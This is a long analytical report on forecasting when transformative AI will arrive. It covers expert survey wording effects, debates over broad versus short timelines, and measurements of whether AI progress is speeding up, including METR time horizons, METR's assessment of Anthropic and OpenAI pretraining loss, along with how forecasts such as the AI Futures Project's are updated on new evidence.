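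Some respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the occupation milestone should arrive no later than the task milestone. Yet in the combined forecasts, the median date is 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

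*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the fact that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But both groups were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The questions also differed in two other ways. Respondents who considered occupations answered questions about particular jobs first, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Only those who considered tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

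The researchers also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents named the year by which the milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The table shows the median answers that Adamczewski reports.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
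| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, researchers put a 50% chance 20 years away when asked to name a year, and 40 years away when asked to name a probability. The average yearly probability at the start of the forecast is 2% with the first wording and 1% with the second. Anyone relying on a single number therefore needs to know which question produced it.

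The result also depends on whether the answers are combined using the mean or the median. For any year in the near future, most respondents give a low probability and a few give a high one, so the mean is well above the median. The original analysis used the mean and reached a 20% chance for tasks by 2031. Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, took the median, and reached 20% only by 2048. Counting from the end of 2023, the first estimate averages 2.5% a year and the second 0.8%. Adamczewski wasn't at all confident that the median was better than the mean, but he found that researchers who cite the survey mostly choose the earlier dates. Of seven publications that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the date for tasks.

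Later surveys give earlier dates but still show these effects. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the survey done in 2024, sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came less than two years after the survey.

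In one of its questions about 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of the state of AI. The Institute first reported the average predicted share as a probability, but corrected this after readers objected. The predicted share equals the probability only if the whole panel is sure to choose the same scenario. For example, an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario predicts a share of 23%, but puts the chance that most of the panel will choose it at zero.

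### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution rather than short or long timelines, giving serious weight to everything from the next few years to the second half of the century. His reason is that many well-informed people disagree, and they come from different fields with different kinds of evidence. A narrow forecast implies that equally well-informed people who disagree with it are very unlikely to be closer to the truth, but they must be closer about half the time. Ord adds that the forecasters' own distributions are broad. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, spread his forecast in early 2026 over several presidential terms.

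A broad distribution doesn't have to give a low probability to the next few years. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of superintelligence arriving in 2028 at 30%, 5% and 1%. If we trust them equally, our probability is their average, 12%, and five-sixths of it comes from the first forecaster. The more sceptical forecasters mostly add probability to later decades.

The argument is weaker if some of the forecasters have fallen behind the evidence. Equal weights make sense for groups that are equally likely to be right, and Todd's comparison suggests that these groups have not been. Averaging also requires forecasts of the same event, and the table's forecasts cover at least five different events. But even someone who gives the panel a weight of only a fifth should still put a good deal of probability on the years after 2040.

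Ord concludes that governments should prepare for transformative AI within a few years, because the world would be least ready if it came that soon. He also concludes that people shouldn't give up on work that takes longer to pay off, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect. On Ord's forecast, there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

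Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of this but that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave three main reasons:

- Work on the early years achieves more, because fewer people do it, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one.
- The early years are quite likely. Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, which is 10% a year throughout. Other experts' views did not move him much towards later dates.
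- Work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines turn out to be long, while the reverse is less often true.

A commenter questioned whether such work does little harm if timelines are long, because AI companies use the prospect of imminent AGI to justify racing ahead. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the claim that a given effort has more expected impact, or leverage, if AGI arrives in the early years. It argues that leverage needs to be estimated separately from probability.

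Suppose a period deserves effort in proportion to its probability times its leverage. On Ord's forecast, the next five years deserve most of the effort only if leverage is more than four times as high then as later, because 80% of the probability comes later. On Greenblatt's forecast, any increase in leverage over later years is enough. The comparison is rough, because Greenblatt's forecast is for automated AI research, which would probably come before Ord's transformative AI. It still suggests that Ord and Greenblatt disagree more about the yearly probabilities than about how to act on them.

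Ord has since accepted that work on short timelines is more neglected and easier to make concrete. In the July interview, he objected only to the blanket advice against working on anything that takes more than a year or two. He wants different people to specialize in different time horizons, so that together they cover the whole distribution.

### Reporting the 10% date

Greg Colbourn thinks forecasts should emphasize the date by which there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived. He believes that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence and probably to human extinction. If so, people who plan around the median date accept an even chance of being too late. In January 2026, he took the chance of AGI that year to be 10%. He compared this to astronomers finding a 10% chance that aliens would land by the end of the year, which he thought would cause a far stronger reaction.

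The argument applies to any precaution that does much less harm than it prevents, whether or not one shares Colbourn's view of extinction. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, and governments will tolerate only a 10% risk of finishing too late, they should start five years before the forecast probability reaches 10%. Ord's forecast reaches 10% in 2029, so they should have started in 2024. If they planned around its median of 2038, they would start in 2033.

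The 10% date is usually less certain than the median. For the panel's experts, straight lines put it in early 2033 and the lognormal in early 2035, but both put the median around 2058. The 10% date also depends on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put the 10% date for all tasks 5 years away when asked for a year, but when asked for the chance within 10 years, gave 10%. One commenter told Colbourn that the chance of AGI in 2026 was below 10%.

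A 10% date is also easy to misunderstand. If forecasts are well calibrated, nine out of ten such dates pass without the event, but Ord worries that the public treats any named year as a prediction that can fail. Adamczewski recommends always giving at least two points, such as the dates for 20% and 80%. Two points show the uncertainty, but if the earlier date is decades away, readers learn very little from them about the next few years. The forecaster has to give a probability for each of those years directly.

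## Is AI progress speeding up? The measurements and their readings

The probability of superintelligence in the next few years depends heavily on how fast AI is improving and whether that pace is still rising. Researchers have measured the pace with benchmarks, internal data from Anthropic, and OpenAI's records of how well its models predict text. Most of these measurements show a speed-up since 2023, but its timing differs between them, and people who accept the same numbers disagree about the cause.

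### What a speed-up can look like

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and similar scales, steady progress appears as a straight line. Suppose such an index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30 points in a single year, roughly as it has for Anthropic's models. At least three different courses of progress could produce that 30-point rise.

| What happened | Gain in the first six months | Gain in the whole year | Gain to expect in the next year |
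|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump of 15 points at the start, then the old slope | 22.5 | 30 | 15 |
| A steeper straight line | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| A slope that keeps rising at a constant rate | 11 | 30 | 60 |

Predictions for the next year differ fourfold, although the year's total is the same. If AI is doing a growing share of AI research, the slope should keep rising. A single improvement in training would more likely cause a jump, and a lasting change in how companies train their models could cause a steeper line. The shape doesn't prove the cause, since faster hiring could also make the slope rise.

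### Time horizons

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI models the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times at a 50% success rate for both sets.

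| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years. But changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The choice of models and fitting method also affects the estimated growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, while doubling every 89 days would mean about 17-fold a year.

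Part of the speed-up comes from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the time horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In its estimates, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

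The best models crossed this easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so even a constant rate of improvement would have looked like a spurt. As a rough check, METR estimates that the time horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, beyond the easy stretch, it rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days. That is slower, but still much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days. However, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and that uncertainty alone allows a doubling time anywhere from 76 to 182 days.

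Errors in timing the human workers matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

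The benchmark has also become too easy for the newest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but we can't rely on them to judge what has happened since.

### Indexes that combine many benchmarks

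Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalizes flexible curves that follow past data closely but predict badly.

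On three of the four measures, the single straight line did worse than accelerating curves. The best description overall was one line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

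WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

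In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to 2024. The best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April of that year, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October. AI gave programmers little help at the time, so automated research probably didn't cause this first speed-up.

The faster growth could also have been temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which used little computing power at first and then quickly grew towards the scale of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning has caught up, it can grow only as fast as a company's total computing power. On this view, the faster growth is a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* also expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

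There was no sign of such a slowdown by late 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful in AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a change of slope in early 2026.

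### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmarks don't cover the models that companies use internally before release. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR estimated this speedup. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and records of AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

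The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared its slope before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Slope since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

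Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding unreleased internal models makes a pure jump hard to defend, and it raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues compared with their model. At the ends of METR's range, the same share would give an AI speedup of 1.2-fold or 2.6-fold.

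METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

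Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR says much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing it might not have ended the dispute.

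Anthropic's own estimates were similar, though. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. It adds that METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got 1.97. A twofold speed-up caused by AI is also the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

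### How much faster the researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must have raised researchers' productivity if it caused most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose training computation and better algorithms each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

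Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If both matter equally, and the number of experiments the company can afford stays on trend, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the faster rate takes more and more help from AI. Cotra estimates that it would take about a tenfold uplift today. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models.

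The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the real uplift were threefold, the same calculation would give algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, so a doubling would need another cause as well.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's data measure something more basic than benchmark scores. A model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts the next token. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

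log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A perfect predictor would score zero. A fall of 0.1 means the model gives the correct tokens about 10% more probability on average (a geometric average, with natural logarithms).

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models (pretrained, but not yet trained with reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio is between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. At the later rate, log-perplexity falls by 0.117 in nine months, more than it fell between GPT-3.5 and February 2026.

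The result is striking because each tenfold increase in computation normally reduces loss by less than the one before, so the curve should flatten if computation grows steadily.

The earlier line may be misleading, however. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. The new tokenizer produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so uncorrected losses would understate the progress made in 2024. That could make the earlier line too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026. Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI's sample is small.

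Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports METR's reading that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The companies used different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

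### Why loss and capability disagree

The trend in OpenAI's loss changed in early 2026, but the trends in the ECI and MCI did not. In 2024 and 2025, by contrast, capability rose quickly while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. For example, GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly improved capability but barely changed the loss.

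On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarizes. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but not how well it uses a long series of tokens to reach an answer. The ECI and MCI reflect both skills because models can write at length when tested. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of long answers until 2025 and more from better prediction since then. If so, a capability index could stay on a straight line even as the main source of its growth changed.

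METR's researchers offer this only as a possibility. If they are right, the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss does not mean that overall progress became seven times as fast, or even that it sped up. Better pretraining might still raise capability later, once developers have applied as much reinforcement learning to the new base models as they did to the old ones.

### Explanations that need less help from AI

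**A delayed change in training.** Nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, by separating the ECI scores by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the best score across all companies did not double its rate of improvement a second time. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speed-ups and that Anthropic adopted it later.

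This would explain why the ECI shows no break in 2026, since Anthropic has replaced OpenAI in the lead while improving at a similar speed. It also affects METR's comparison, because Anthropic's rate between March 2024 and October 2025 is an unusually low baseline if its models had not yet gained the full benefit of reasoning training. METR lists this among the ways its estimate could be too high.

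The timing doesn't match perfectly. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, so the delay must have been in scaling up its reasoning training rather than in adopting the method. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. Outsiders can't tell how well those data counter nostalgebraist's argument, because the public version omits the relevant evidence.

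Total AI revenue growth can speed up when a faster-growing company takes the lead, even if no company's own growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

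**A backlog of improvements.** The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI's loss data mostly show two years of ordinary research appearing at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the accumulated ideas and use computing power it could not exploit before.

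If the 0.117 fall in OpenAI's loss since February took nine months plus two idle years to prepare, it amounts to about 0.04 a year. Leaving those two years out of the earlier period raises its rate from 0.022 to roughly 0.05 a year. On this reading, OpenAI's underlying pace has hardly changed. But this doesn't explain Anthropic, whose loss had no such pause before 2026 and still seems to have started falling faster.

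In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and found that a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one then fits well too. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination. With an old slope of 15 points a year, the combination predicts a gain of about 25 points over the next year, instead of the 29 on METR's line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

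Dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would mean that progress is accelerating. Dprkay's reasons for doubt include that the number of researchers has grown, that the errors are large enough to hide the true shape of the trend, and that such indexes may tend to produce straight lines because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models.

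### What would tell the readings apart

New capability scores should let us tell fairly soon whether progress has made a one-off jump, moved to a steeper line, or taken on a rising slope. In the example with a 30-point year, the next six months would bring about 7.5 points after a jump, 15 on a steeper line, and 26 with a rising slope. Epoch AI's interval for a single strong model is about seven points wide, so scores from a few models could be enough to tell a rising slope from a jump. Telling a jump from a steeper line might take a full year. This works only if the benchmarks contain enough tasks that the newest models still fail. The scores should also include unreleased models and date each model from the end of its training, because a company that delays one release and hurries the next can create a jump in the scores.

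If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's loss will stop falling so rapidly once the company has used up its backlog and spare computing power. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, a backlog would be a poor explanation. Nostalgebraist's explanation implies that Anthropic's slope will stay near its present value, so a second clear increase without another new training method would be strong evidence against it.

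Finding the cause requires data that benchmarks can't provide. The most useful data would be monthly figures for how much computation a company needs to reach a fixed level of capability, along with its staff numbers, its computing power for experiments and the scale of its reinforcement learning. METR saw much of this data at Anthropic but couldn't publish it. A company could also give its newest model to a random half of its research projects and compare their results with the other half's. This would measure how much the model helps without relying on researchers' impressions, but the projects would have to be large enough to resemble the work that improves models.

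## How new evidence changes the shape of the forecast

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to publish new dates within two weeks. The finding had made some possible futures more likely relative to others. A forecast also has to change when a year passes without the milestone, and that change is easier to calculate.

### When a year passes without arrival

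Once a year has passed without the milestone, the forecaster removes its probability and scales up the rest so that the total is 100% again. If year s has just ended, the new probability for a later year t is

p′(t) = p(t) / (1 − F(s)).

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026 and he has learned nothing else, he should divide every remaining probability by 0.91. This raises each by about a tenth, so the 6% becomes 6.6%. The median moves later, to the date that was previously the 54.5th percentile, because 9% plus half of the remaining 91% is 54.5%.

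When a year passes without the milestone, the hazards for later years stay the same, because p(t) and 1 − F(t−1) grow by the same factor. Any fall in the hazard from one year to the next was already visible in the original curve. The forecaster therefore only needs to rescale the probabilities, without making a new judgement.

### When a measurement arrives

A measurement can change the hazards as well. Suppose a forecaster has simulated many histories, and then someone measures how much AI is speeding up research. Each history gets a new weight:

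new weight = old weight × likelihood,

where the likelihood is the chance of getting that measurement if the history is the true one. The forecaster then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

In this invented example, 70 of 100 equally likely histories are slow, 26 are middling and 4 are fast. The milestone has a 5% chance of arriving next year in the slow histories, 20% in the middling ones and 85% in the fast ones. The overall chance is 3.5% + 5.2% + 3.4%, or about 12%. If an exact measurement fits only the fast histories, the other 96 drop out and the chance rises to 85%. But if the measurement is noisy, slow histories sometimes produce a high reading too.

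| Kind of history | Number | Chance of arrival next year | Likelihood of the noisy reading | Number × likelihood | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 5% | 0.05 | 3.5 | 23.5% |
| Middling | 26 | 20% | 0.3 | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Fast | 4 | 85% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 24.2% |

The chance that superintelligence will arrive next year is now only about 32%. Slow histories rarely produce such a reading, but there are so many of them that they still make up nearly a quarter of the total.

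If each history keeps the same chance of arrival every year, we can also see what happens to the rest of the curve.

| Period | Before the measurement | After the noisy reading | After the exact reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12.1% | 32.2% | 85.0% |
| Year 2 | 8.0% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Year 3 | 6.6% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Years 4–10 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 0.3% |
| Later | 44.7% | 19.7% | 0.0% |

The noisy reading moves probability from the distant future to the next few years and hardly affects years 4 to 10. The exact reading removes almost all the probability after the third year. How far a forecast should move therefore depends as much on the measurement error as on the measured value.

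### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project's frequent forecast revisions include both kinds of update, as well as changes that came from rebuilding its model.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before it automates coding |
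| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | During 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The table understates how far the forecasts moved, because the milestone changed. In December 2025 it changed from AGI to an Automated Coder (AC), which is easier to build, so the forecasts slipped by more than the dates show. In November 2026 it changed from an AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is harder to build, so the jump toward earlier dates was also larger than it looks.

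In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing its scenario. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The essay suggests reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which means about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

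In December 2025, the new model changed the group's views more than any new evidence about AI did. Kokotajlo felt that AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and put more probability on both very early and very late dates, which produced his 9% and 6%. He also thought it more likely than not that progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two.

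By April 2026, no slowdown had appeared. The AI Futures Project added METR's new tasks and newly tested models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. At that rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder (AC) to a third of its previous length, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) shifted about a year and a half earlier, roughly as much as those for AC.

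In August 2026, the group replaced much of its method, but its forecasts moved less than they had in April. Kokotajlo put AC one month earlier than his model's date because the predictions in *AI 2027* had been holding up well.

### How AI 2027's predictions did

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by February 2026. For each quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. They concluded that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but they considered the last two figures less reliable.

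The results were uneven. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. Progress in time horizons was 104% as fast as in a central run of the 2025 model, but 66% as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

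A pace is easy to convert into a date. In the scenario, AI starts to take over coding completely at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication, so

months needed = 21 / pace.

At 65%, that takes 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it takes 28 months, until August 2027, and at 60% it takes 35 months, until March 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later on. After correcting for this, they had the scenario reaching full coding automation in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

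By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. It also noted that China apparently hasn't consolidated its AI companies into a national project, which the scenario had predicted by mid-2026, and that the leading companies' security was worse than predicted.

An average over such different quantities can hide a failure on the one that matters most. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's measured contribution to software research was only 17% of what the group had predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is also evidence that AI is useful. The 17% score was low partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much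 AI was already helping in early 2025.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for the following April. Nine months earlier, a closely related quantity had been among the scenario's least accurate predictions. Either AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily fast during 2026 or the two methods of estimating it disagree, and probably both are partly true.

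### The November calculation

The group left its August model and parameter distributions unchanged but kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up overall progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the histories remained. The median date for SAR in those histories was February 2027.

The group compared this with several simpler extrapolations.

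| Method | SAR arrives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the full model | February 2027 | A 1.7-fold speed-up now, and more as AI improves |
| Extending the growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but doesn't increase |
| Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The gain from each extra point keeps growing |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
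| A toy model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 | Better software alone is enough for accelerating progress |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 | Exponential growth, with accurate self-reports |

The ECI method gives two dates, based on different assumptions about the past year. If the staff's reports are accurate, the date is December. If AI was contributing almost nothing a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, and that faster growth gives a date of July.

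The filtered model gives the earliest dates for two reasons. It allows automation to speed up progress further, which most of the other models don't. It also usually assumes that AI's research taste was already high in September 2026. In the median history that passes the filter, AI's research taste at that date equals that of a median human researcher.

A further filter moved the forecast later. The group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, which removes histories in which AI's contribution grew even faster. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the extra speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months, which is fast but slower than in most of the histories that passed the first filter. The second measurement matters so much because a growth rate can't be calculated from a single value.

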